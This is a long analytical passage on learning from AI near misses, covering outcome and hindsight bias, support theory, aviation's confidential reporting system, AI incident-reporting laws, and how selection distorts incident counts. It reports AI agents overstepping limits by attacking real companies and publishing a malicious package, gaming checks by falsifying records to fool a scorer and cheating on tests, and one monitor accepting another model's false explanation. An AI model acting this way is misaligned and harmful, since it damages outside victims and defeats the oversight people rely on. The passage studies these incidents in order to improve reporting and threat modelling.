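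In one case, a physician decides that a 55-year-old man with chest pain should have a bypass operation. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students knew everything relevant that the physician knew, so the result was no evidence of whether the decision was wise. Yet they rated the decision 0.85 on average if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70 points. Students gave both versions the same rating in 46% of the pairs, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

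That problem does not affect *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered study of 692 people, because each participant saw only one ending. On average, participants rated the decision to operate 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Only 44 people said that the outcome should not count, and even they rated the decision higher when it succeeded. The average participant firmly favoured counting it. Many people who show outcome bias may therefore believe that outcomes should count, and not see the bias as a mistake.

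Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is useful evidence about a decision if the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, or if the odds are uncertain. Someone drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck learns what is in it, but would learn nothing from an ordinary deck if each card were replaced. Outsiders know fairly little about what OpenAI's staff understood on 27 June, when they found agents using a message board and let the run continue, so the attack on Hugging Face in July is some evidence that the staff had overlooked something. An internal investigator who can read the staff's messages and interview them needs that evidence much less. She should reach nearly the same verdict on the June decision whether or not other agents later attacked anyone.

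After a near miss, outcome bias usually protects the people in charge, as it did the project manager in the NASA experiments. It also affects which decisions get reviewed. Baron and Hershey remark that governments don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. Aiyer and colleagues cite research finding that basketball coaches are more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even a narrow one that provides very little information. A coach who wins by a point has almost the same evidence but less reason to feel that anything needs changing.

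A downward counterfactual can remove this protection by giving reviewers an imaginary disaster to blame someone for. In Baron and Hershey's experiments with gambles, people rated a choice more highly if the rejected option turned out badly, so an outcome that nobody experienced can also affect how people judge a decision. A reviewer could avoid replacing one bias with another by judging the decision only on what people knew at the time, before reading any worse versions of the event.

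### Thinking they should have seen it coming

Hindsight bias can affect how people judge a near miss, because the incident happened even though the catastrophe did not. Anyone reviewing the AISI test after July 2026 knows that an agent tried to put malicious code into a stranger's software. That knowledge makes it harder to judge whether AISI's staff were careless, because the attempt now seems like something they should have expected.

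Fischhoff's experiments suggest that knowing an outcome changes which facts seem relevant to it. Students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was to the outcome, on a scale of one to seven. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read that the British had won gave it 5.8, compared with 4.3 among students who read no ending and 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. An investigator who searches old emails for warnings is in the same position as the students who were told the British had won, because she already knows which sentences matter. Roese and Vohs (2012) warn that new tools for visualising data could increase hindsight bias. A tidy diagram of an agent's activity might well make its next step look more predictable than it was.

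The magnitude 9.0 earthquake that struck Japan in March 2011 is a difficult case. Hazard modellers had relied on a leading seismologist's view that earthquakes in the region could not exceed magnitude 8.2. In 2007, however, Japanese engineering geologists at a meeting heard a conjecture that an earthquake in the year 869 had been around magnitude 9. Woo argues that this possibility alone should have been enough for nuclear companies to consider reviewing their precautions.

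That seems right for a nuclear plant, where a review costs little compared with an accident. But the conjecture now looks like a clear warning partly because it came true. To judge whether the companies were unreasonable, an investigator would also need to know how many other alarming conjectures geologists made in those years, how well supported they were, and how many never came true.

Woo's account of the attacks of 11 September 2001 raises a similar question. According to an aide, Osama bin Laden thought of flying an airliner into a building when he heard about the EgyptAir crash of 1999. This is good evidence that someone could have imagined the attack at the time, which is all Woo claims. It does not show that an analyst who imagined it should have thought it likely.

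Believing that an incident was foreseeable can also stop people from learning from it. If AISI's staff come to think they always expected agents to attack outsiders, they have little reason to ask what was wrong with their threat model. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the extreme result as "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future". Fischhoff adds that punishing people for mistakes in a fallible system, without trying to improve the system, is unfair and self-defeating. For AISI, improving the system means explaining why experienced staff considered the old precautions adequate, as well as listing the signs they missed.

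### What counterfactuals do to hindsight

Some counterfactuals reduce hindsight bias. *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977) reports studies in which people read about scientific experiments that could have gone either way. Those who learned the result of the first trial were more confident that later trials would repeat it than those who had only imagined that result. Asking people to consider how the opposite result could have come about reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Chen and colleagues replicated the basic effect with 608 people and found an effect size of 0.40 standard deviations. This is evidence for the bias but not for the remedy, though Roese and Vohs also conclude in their review that considering other causal explanations can help.

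Downward counterfactuals should help reduce hindsight bias. Someone who asks how a harmless event could have ended badly is considering the opposite result, so she should become less sure that the event was bound to end well.

Other counterfactuals increase hindsight bias. Roese and Maniar (1997), in *Perceptions of purple*, studied spectators at Northwestern University's American football games and found that thinking about counterfactuals could make the result seem more predictable. One explanation, from Petrocelli (2012), is that a counterfactual often draws attention to a cause. A fan who thinks "we would have lost without that interception" has also found a reason for the win, which makes the win seem less surprising.

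The two findings are compatible, and the same sentence about an AI incident could have either effect. "The malicious code would have gone in if the maintainer had not read it" might remind a reader that maintainers sometimes don't read carefully, or it might persuade her that the attack could never have worked, because maintainers read the code. An analyst who wants the first effect should describe how the maintainer might have approved the change, perhaps by trusting the fake reviewer at the end of a long day, rather than only name the barrier that held.

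Asking for too many alternatives can also backfire. In 2002, the psychologists Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker told people the outcome of the war between the British and the Gurkhas, then asked them to list either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. People asked for ten showed more hindsight bias, apparently because they found the task hard and took the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome had been inevitable. *Twisted pair* (Roese, 2004) describes the same effect.

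Woo's parlour game ends when it has become hard to think of another plausible change, and that difficulty may leave players with the impression that the event was safer than it was. The effect is weaker in a group than for someone working alone, because each player has to think of only a few changes. Still, it would be sensible to ask players for probabilities early in the game, before they get stuck.

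Feeling that a disaster was close does not necessarily correct hindsight bias either. According to Roese, people can be very aware of a close alternative and still be no less certain about the real outcome. A reader of AISI's report might be alarmed by how near the agent came and still believe that someone was always going to stop it.

### When an imagined disaster seems too likely

A more serious objection to downward counterfactuals is that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. In a study published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had won. Each group then thought its imagined winner was more likely to win. Imagining a victory provides no evidence about how people will vote, so at least one group must have shifted its estimate in the wrong direction.

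Imagining a worse version of an incident can reveal real information. An analyst who works through each step may notice that a password was still valid or that nobody was on duty. She should change her estimate because of facts like these, not because she can now picture the attack. The debate over genetic engineering in the 1970s shows how easily people overlook this difference. By one account, biologists raised hypothetical dangers out of caution, the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

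Merely describing a risk in more detail can also raise people's estimates. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory, which holds that people judge the probability of descriptions, not of events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind when someone reads it. The judged probability of A rather than B is then:

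P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for B. Suppose that someone splits A into two parts, A₁ and A₂, which cannot both happen and together cover everything in A. The theory says that the parts have at least as much support between them as the whole:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Usually they have more, because the details remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make those possibilities more vivid.

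Tversky and Koehler asked people to estimate the probability that a death in the United States was due to particular causes. One group put natural causes at 58% on average. Another group gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which adds up to 73%. Estimates for unnatural causes also rose, from 32% as a single category to a total of 53% when the researchers divided it into accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes.

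Natural causes accounted for more than nine in ten American deaths. Splitting the category therefore moved the estimate for natural causes closer to the truth, but moved the estimate for unnatural causes, which was already too high, further from it. A longer list raises estimates in both cases, so it reduces an underestimate but makes an overestimate worse.

The same thing can happen to an analyst studying an AI incident. Suppose she gives "something worse happens" a probability of 10%. A colleague then lists five ways the incident could have been worse, and she gives each one 4%. If no two can happen together and the five cover everything she meant by "something worse", she has raised her estimate to 20%.

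In support theory, "something worse" might have a support of 1 and "nothing worse" a support of 9, which gives "something worse" a judged probability of 10%. If each of the five named routes has a support of 0.375 against the same 9 for everything else, its judged probability is 0.375 / 9.375, or 4%. Together, the five routes have a support of 1.875, nearly twice that of the general phrase, although nobody has learned anything new about the incident.

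If more than one route can happen at once, adding their probabilities overstates the total risk. Five independent routes with a 4% chance each add up to 20%, but the chance that at least one happens is 18.5%. This is still far more than 10%, so overlap explains only a little of the increase in this example.

The contradiction shows that at least one of her answers is wrong, but not which. Perhaps she had forgotten that a trusting user might run the agent's code on an everyday computer, in which case the list was a useful reminder and 10% was too low. If she had already thought of all five routes, the increase probably came from the wording. Small probabilities are also hard to judge. Few people can tell a 4% risk from a 2% one, and an analyst who never writes down less than 1% will give a list of 50 routes a total of at least 50%, even if most of them are absurd.

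Experts make this mistake too. In 2001, Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow published a study of how specialists in international politics think about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which many people regard as a near miss for nuclear war. The experts estimated how likely a peaceful ending and a more violent one had been at various points in the crisis. Those who considered specific ways the crisis could have escalated gave the violent endings higher probabilities. Their probabilities for peace and violence added up to more than one, although the two together cannot exceed one.

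This study is the closest there is to a test of downward counterfactual analysis, since the experts were imagining worse versions of a real near miss in their own field. Tetlock and Lebow also found that experts with a more open-minded style of thinking were more susceptible. That is a problem because organisations would presumably choose open-minded people to imagine disasters. Since nobody knows how likely war really was in 1962, the study shows that the experts' estimates were inconsistent, but not whether they overestimated the danger of war after imagining it or underestimated it before.

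Hindsight lowers an analyst's estimate of how likely a catastrophe was, while imagining the catastrophe raises it. There is no reason to expect these two errors to be the same size and cancel out, so the analyst needs ways to control each of them.

### Recording estimates first

The simplest precaution is to write down a probability before anyone writes a scenario. If the analyst in the example has recorded her 10%, she can't later persuade herself that she always thought 20%. Her colleagues can also see that her estimate doubled after she read the list, and ask her which item was new to her.

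However, recording an estimate doesn't seem to change how foreseeable an outcome feels. Blank, Bernstein and colleagues tested the common belief that scientists who preregister their studies are less prone to hindsight bias, in *Preregistration and hindsight bias*. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports that they questioned 351 people presenting posters at conferences and found a correlation of −0.01 between preregistering a study and how expected its results seemed afterwards. They measured only how expected the results felt, so a written record may still help someone who goes back and reads it.

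An analyst usually starts work after a near miss, when she already knows that no disaster followed. Hindsight may therefore have influenced her first estimate, even if she writes it down before reading any scenarios. It would be better to record estimates before the event. AISI could ask its staff before each test how likely an agent is to act against outsiders, and how likely such an action is to cause harm. Most of these forecasts would never be needed, but after an incident they would show what staff had expected.

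### Making the totals add up

Another remedy is to require that the probabilities of all the possible endings add up to 100%. This would have caught the mistake that Tetlock and Lebow's experts made. In the example, the analyst gave 20% to the five worse routes, while her original answer implied 90% for "nothing worse". The total is 110%, so something has to change. She could correct it in several ways:

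| Correction | Each worse route | Any worse outcome | Nothing worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original 10% and share it out | 2% | 10% | 90% |
| Reduce everything in proportion | 3.6% | 18% | 82% |
| Keep the five routes at 4% each | 4% | 20% | 80% |

All three rows add up correctly, and the rule gives no reason to prefer any of them. Reducing everything in proportion leaves most of the increase in place, so it is less neutral than it sounds. The rule is useful mainly because the analyst has to notice the conflict and explain how she resolved it. If she can't name a route that she had overlooked, the first row is the most defensible, because she has learned nothing new from the list.

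Making probabilities add up to 100% doesn't prevent hindsight bias either. Fischhoff told the students that their four probabilities should do so, but believing an ending was true still raised the probability they gave it and lowered those they gave the others.

### Giving harmless endings the same attention

If imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely, an analyst can try to offset this by imagining the opposite outcome with equal care. A harmless near miss leaves few better outcomes to imagine, but the analyst can imagine many other ways it could have ended harmlessly. In AISI's incident, for example, the public warning or the alert might still have prevented harm if the maintainer had approved the malicious code. When an event did damage, as at Hugging Face, the analyst can also imagine versions in which it did less.

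Support theory predicts that this should help. In the example, the list of worse routes increased the support for "something worse" from 1 to 1.875. If an equally detailed list of harmless endings increased the support for "nothing worse" by the same factor, from 9 to about 16.9, the probability of a worse outcome would return to 10%. The two increases cancel exactly only because the example assumes equal factors. A detailed description may increase the support for a dramatic disaster more than for a harmless ending.

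The analyst should also keep both lists short. The experiment by Sanna and colleagues suggests that if she struggles to think of a tenth harmless ending, she may conclude that the disaster was nearly inevitable. A few good endings on each list are probably better than a quota. This remedy seems worth trying because it takes little effort and also makes the worse versions more realistic by reminding her of the people who would have reacted.

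### Separating the people who imagine from the people who estimate

An organisation can also ask one group to write the scenarios and another to estimate their probabilities, as in one proposal for modelling AI risks. People who spend a day writing a scenario are likely to remember it vividly and may want it to be important. Someone who has only read half a page about it should be less attached.

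Separating the estimators from the scenario writers will not by itself solve the problem of long lists. The people who estimated how likely each cause of death was had not written the list, yet their estimates still added up to too much. An estimator who receives five polished scenarios and no description of a harmless outcome will probably overestimate the danger, as the writers would.

The separation is more useful if the organisation gives different estimators different information. It could ask some only how likely a worse outcome was, and give others the full list of routes as well. If the first group answers 10% and the second 20%, the gap shows how much the estimate depends on the list. The organisation can then report both figures, along with any route the first group overlooked.

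It could also hide the ending. Someone who has never heard of the incident could read the record up to the maintainer's decision, then estimate the chance that the maintainer would approve the code. Like Fischhoff's students who read no ending, she would make her estimate without hindsight about the outcome. This is hardly possible for an attack that has been in the news for months, but a company could do it within days of an internal near miss, before most of its staff have learned how the event ended.

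## How near misses are reported and which ones stay unseen

All of these precautions depend on someone noticing and recording a near miss. Pilots in the United States have had a safe way to report their own mistakes since 1976. AI has no widely used equivalent, so the public mostly learns of a near miss when a company decides to publish it or a victim discovers an attack.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

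In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, as Hooey recounts in *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2021). A United Airlines incident had foreshadowed the crash two months earlier, but the airline shared information about it only within the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975 but had received no reports after six months. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the information, and suggested NASA instead. The FAA agreed to fund a new system run by NASA, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976.

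Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators can send reports to NASA, and the FAA offers them limited immunity in return. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and can prove that she sent a report within ten days, the FAA may still find that she broke it but will not fine her or suspend her licence. The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or signs that she is not competent to fly. She also can't use it if the FAA has found that she committed another violation in the previous five years.

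Two analysts read each report within five working days. They look for urgent hazards, group reports of the same event and choose some for full analysis, which may include a telephone call to the reporter. NASA then sends back the strip of the form with the reporter's name on it as proof of reporting. It removes all other identifying details and destroys the original. Anyone can search the finished records online.

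NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, but it can alert people who have the authority to do so. By the end of 2023 it had sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that nobody would mistake a piece of pavement for an active part of the airfield. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts gave different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a navigation beacon.

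### Why the number of reports is not a rate

A single report can be enough to prove that a chart is wrong. Even two million reports can't establish how often pilots make a particular mistake, because the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = flights × events per flight × share of events reported

NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%. The pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the fall doesn't measure a change in safety. We can adjust for the number of flights because it is on record, but nobody knows what share of events people report. If near collisions fell by half while crews became twice as likely to report them, NASA would receive as many reports of them as before.

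NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. Some of that growth probably comes from the airlines' own reporting programmes, which can pass reports to NASA electronically. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 such programmes. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about statistical claims based only on the number of reports. It adds that airlines now use flight data to detect unusual events automatically, which may change what crews tell NASA.

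The immunity probably also affects which events people report. A pilot who flew at the wrong altitude may file a report to protect their licence, but a pilot who broke no rule and noticed a confusing sign would report it only to help others. The database may therefore overrepresent rule violations relative to other hazards.

### Copying the system for AI

In 2023, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties proposed a similar system for AI, in which developers and the organisations that use their systems would report near misses voluntarily and confidentially, without fear of punishment. Shrishak argued that existing catalogues of AI incidents rely on news reports, which usually appear only after someone has been harmed.

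Three years later, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that no such system was in wide use. Public databases have grown, but they lack much of what an investigator needs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that because these databases are voluntary, they usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. Meanwhile, lawmakers have focused on mandatory reporting of serious incidents.

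Parts of aviation's reporting system are hard to copy for AI. The FAA can offer pilots immunity because it has the power to take away their licences. An AI engineer has no licence and is more likely to fear her employer. A pilot also usually knows when she has almost hit another aircraft, but a company may run thousands of agents overnight with nobody watching. Removing names from reports would protect an AI company less than it protects a pilot. If a report described 1,200 agents organising themselves on a message board, most people in the industry could guess which company it came from.

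Who receives the reports may matter as much as what they contain. The pilots' union insisted on keeping reports away from the FAA, but AI developers in California and New York have to send theirs to the state. California's Office of Emergency Services can share the reports it receives with other state agencies and the federal government. Giving the government this access is reasonable for a catastrophe, but it would discourage a company from volunteering an embarrassing near miss.

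### Which events the rules cover

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, calls an event an AI incident if it leads to harm and an AI hazard if it could plausibly have led to harm. The harms include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of certain legal rights and damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD also runs a monitor of news reports about AI incidents and hazards. Each entry in the monitor, such as *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Target Autonomous AI Agents and Enterprises* (2025), includes an explanation of its label.

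The AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts submissions from anyone, doesn't separate harms from near harms. It covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system.

These definitions help people classify events but do not require anyone to report them. The EU's AI Act requires reports only of a "serious incident", which must involve actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for any other serious incident.

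California's law, SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the law, lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

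The AISI incident, in which a maintainer refused malicious code from an Anthropic model, shows how much these definitions differ.

| Definition | Does it cover the event? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Probably not | Investigators found no harm |
| OECD hazard | Yes | The code could plausibly have done harm |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | It was a near harm to people's property |
| EU serious incident | No | The definition requires serious harm |
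| California critical safety incident | Probably not | The agent deceived a stranger, not Anthropic, and nobody was hurt |

If the agent had instead been doing ordinary work at Anthropic and had falsified its records to hide the same attack from the company's monitor, the EU's definition still would not cover the event, but California's might. Anthropic would have to report it only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is doubtful for an attack on a project with two or three downloads per release.

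OpenAI's agents came closer to meeting California's definition in July, when some falsified their records to fool a scorer they believed was checking their work. The test was meant to measure hacking, so the exception for tests that provoke deception might not apply. Lawyers could still dispute whether a faked record makes 50 deaths materially more likely.

A California incident report would also be of little use for a downward counterfactual. The law requires the form to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. It does not require the form to cover which barriers failed or what stopped the event.

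The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals and replaces an earlier version of the law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the new version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, so it leaves out most of the same near misses. Its reporting deadline is 72 hours, which is shorter than California's. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says that developers must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

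New York opened a website on 10 November 2026 for large developers to register. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the incident reports will be exempt from the state's public records law, as they are in California. A week after the website opened, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

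### Should companies have to report near misses?

Dixon and Frase, whom Sidhu and colleagues cite, argue that reporting should be compulsory for all AI incidents, including near misses, mainly because other companies can't learn from an event they never hear about. OpenAI's agents took over an internal service in June 2026, but OpenAI did not disclose this until after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic started checking its own tests two days after OpenAI's announcement in July and found that its models had also attacked real companies.

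OpenAI made its announcement without any law requiring reports of near misses, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public. A company whose near miss has no outside victim is under much less pressure to disclose it.

The most practical objection to requiring a full report of every case is the burden on companies and regulators. In its own tests of models that companies had shared with it, METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. AISI reported on 21 July, a week before its alert, that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. If every such case required a full report, officials could spend their time on minor ones, such as agents that altered a test script.

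NASA receives about 100,000 reports a year, reads each one briefly and analyses only some in detail. An AI regulator could do the same, or ask companies for monthly totals of minor cases and full reports of serious ones. Totals would also help with problems that look trivial individually but are serious when widespread, which is one reason people give for reporting all incidents.

Vagueness is harder to deal with, because two honest people can disagree about whether a worse outcome was credible. Fining a company for failing to report something nobody can define would be unfair. Lawmakers could avoid most of this problem by listing reportable actions instead of outcomes. For example, a company might have to report any agent that enters an outside system without permission or falsifies its own records. California's clause on deception starts by naming an action, but its requirement of materially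 increased catastrophic risk makes it vague again.

A list of actions can omit events that nobody anticipated. For example, nobody would have thought to include an agent starting a message board before one did. The list would need regular revision, and companies would need somewhere to report events that are not on it.

Compulsory reporting may also give companies a reason not to look for incidents. California's deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company that never reads its agents' records may have nothing to report. A careful company would then appear to have more near misses than a careless one, and attract more attention from regulators and journalists.

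Lawmakers could protect companies that report promptly and require them to search their records. Confidentiality would help too, but it keeps other companies from learning from the incident. From 2027, California will publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, but only in anonymous and aggregated form. NASA can publish detailed records of pilots' reports and still keep them confidential, because it removes the names and there are too many pilots for anyone to guess who wrote them.

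The best arrangement is probably compulsory reporting for a short list of specific actions, and a voluntary, confidential system for everything else, run by an organisation that can't punish anyone. This would still miss every event that nobody has noticed.

### Searching old records

Anthropic began searching for such events on 23 July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. By 24 July, Anthropic had found three incidents across six runs. It found a fourth in August.

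| Model | What it did | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran | July |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | August |

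These incidents did some harm, but at least one was also a near miss for something worse. Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI, the website most people use to install software written in Python. A security company's scanner ran the package and leaked login details, which the agent used to get further into that company's systems. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. If they had not, many more people might have installed it.

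Anthropic reached two of the three organisations it first identified, and neither had noticed the attack. A system that relies on reports could not have collected these incidents, because nobody knew about them.

The first search missed the fourth incident because the AI agent Anthropic used to decide which records to examine overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which reduced the total to 9.2 million records, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

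This is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. Finding four out of four incidents is still consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a search that catches as few as 47% of all such incidents. Anthropic also already knew about the four and may have designed the search with them in mind.

The search could also miss some kinds of event. A filter for internet access would probably miss an agent that attacked only the company's internal systems, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July. Claude might accept another Claude model's false explanation, as one of Anthropic's monitors did when tested on the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic reported only on cases at least as severe as the four, so the search provides little information about milder near misses.

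Anthropic's first account of the incidents was also partly wrong. On 30 July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing their task, and admitted that it had relied too heavily on their stated beliefs. A 72-hour deadline would make such mistakes more common. The remedy is to let companies correct their reports, as California does, and to treat early explanations as provisional.

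AISI also searched its old tests after its own incident. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* says the search covered about 40,000 records containing nearly four million messages, but does not give the result. If AISI found nothing, and the search could detect every case, AISI could be 95% confident that fewer than about one run in 13,000 had involved similar behaviour. If the search could detect only half of the cases, the limit would be about one in 6,700.

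Neither figure would apply to the latest models, because many of the old runs presumably involved weaker models that could not have carried out such an attack. If only 1,000 runs used a capable model with open internet access, and no such attacks were found in them, the rate for runs like these could still be as high as one in 330.

Searches and reports should therefore complement each other. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. An agent's records contain what it wrote and did, but the recipient of a suspicious email may be the first to realise that something is wrong.

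### How METR collected its 44 cases

METR combined several sources in its list of agents that acted against their users' intentions, the same list whose severity grades were discussed earlier:

| Source | Cases |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's published safety reports on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

METR picked the 18 cases from its own tests out of more than 100 successful attempts at cheating, choosing the ones it found most interesting in a quick review. For the 24 public cases, an AI agent searched published documents, and METR included every individual incident that had enough detail. METR left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

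Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 public cases. This could mean that its models behave worse than OpenAI's, or equally that Anthropic publishes more about its models' bad behaviour. Readers can't tell from the list which explanation is right.

Selection also weakens one of METR's more comforting findings, that no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. If an agent had done either, the incident would have been much less likely to reach METR's list. METR acknowledges that companies may have failed to catch or report much more severe incidents.

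The proportion of deceptive cases is uncertain for a similar reason. Of the 44 cases, 25 (57%) involved both overreach and deception. If such cases were five times as likely as others to make the list because they are more interesting, the true proportion would be about 21%. But deception also makes a case harder to detect, and correcting for that would raise the estimate.

### How selection distorts a rate

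Such a list can be misleading. In an invented example, two companies each run 100,000 agent tasks in a year. Company A monitors its agents closely and publishes half of what it finds. Company B hardly monitors its agents and publishes a quarter of what it finds.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Near misses | 100 | 400 |
| Near misses the company finds | 80 | 40 |
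| Near misses it publishes | 40 | 10 |

A reader of the published cases would think Company A's agents were four times as dangerous as Company B's, when the opposite is true. Dividing the 50 published cases by the 200,000 tasks gives a rate of 0.025%, a tenth of the real rate. If Company B improved its monitoring and found 200 of its near misses instead of 40, it would publish 50 cases, five times as many as before, even though its agents behaved the same way.

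The same problem affects trends. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, in which researchers collected 698 credible cases of scheming from more than 180,000 transcripts. The cases became 4.9 times as frequent between October 2025 and March 2026, while online discussion of scheming grew by a factor of only 1.7, so more discussion is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But developers released many new models and agents in those months, and if people were giving agents five times as many tasks by the end, the rate per task might not have risen.

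Even when the total number of tasks is known, it may be the wrong denominator for an incident rate. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, compared with six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times higher, but AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic's total includes runs in which the model may not have had it. A fair comparison would count only runs with internet access, and Anthropic has not published that number.

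It is also unclear what should count as one incident. Anthropic counted four runs by Opus 4.7 as a single incident because all four attacked the same company. AISI described its own case as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. Anyone who combines the two organisations' figures has to choose one unit first.

A company could estimate the rate of near misses by having people read randomly chosen runs in full. If they found three near misses in 1,000 runs, the true rate would probably be between 0.06% and 0.9%. This would work well for common problems such as cheating, but it would be nearly useless for attacks as rare as those in Anthropic's first search. A random sample of 1,000 runs from that search would have had about a 96% chance of containing none.

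## Whether the analysis improves threat models

Even a complete record of near misses would be worth little if it improved nobody's threat model. Improvement could mean that an analyst finds a harmful path she had missed, that her probabilities become more accurate, or that someone changes a safeguard before the harm happens. An exercise can achieve one of these without the others. For example, Shirley Laska foresaw the flooding of New Orleans a year before it happened, but the city's flood defences still failed.

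The evidence is strongest for finding new paths, though it comes mostly from individual cases. Pilots' reports revealed the danger of flying behind a Boeing 757 before it caused accidents, and AISI's scenarios based on the July attack exposed similar behaviour in a newer model. In both cases people learned from real events, which supports studying near misses but gives weaker support for imagining worse versions of them.

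AI threat models have many gaps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) argues that most descriptions of catastrophic risks are vague and give few concrete steps from today's systems to a disaster. To describe a worse version of a real incident, an analyst must specify such steps, for example who approves the malicious code and what the agent does with a stolen login. But the number of new paths to disaster is a poor measure of success, since a team can always raise it by adding absurd ones.

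### Airlines and banks

Researchers have studied what happens to organisations after near misses to find out whether safeguards change in time. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examines data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007. It uses Poisson regression, a statistical method for counts such as the number of accidents, with fixed effects. In a study like this, fixed effects compare each airline with itself over time, so that lasting differences between careful and careless airlines do not distort the result. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger.

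Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines paid attention to fires on board and ice on the wings, which had caused accidents before, but looked less closely at events such as an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have been stationary. A downward counterfactual seems useful for such events, because the rolling aircraft looks dangerous only to someone who imagines another one landing.

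But the study did not test whether imagining that would have made airlines safer. Perhaps the unremarkable events really were less dangerous, in which case airlines had little to gain from studying them. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare airlines that investigated such events thoroughly with airlines that did not.

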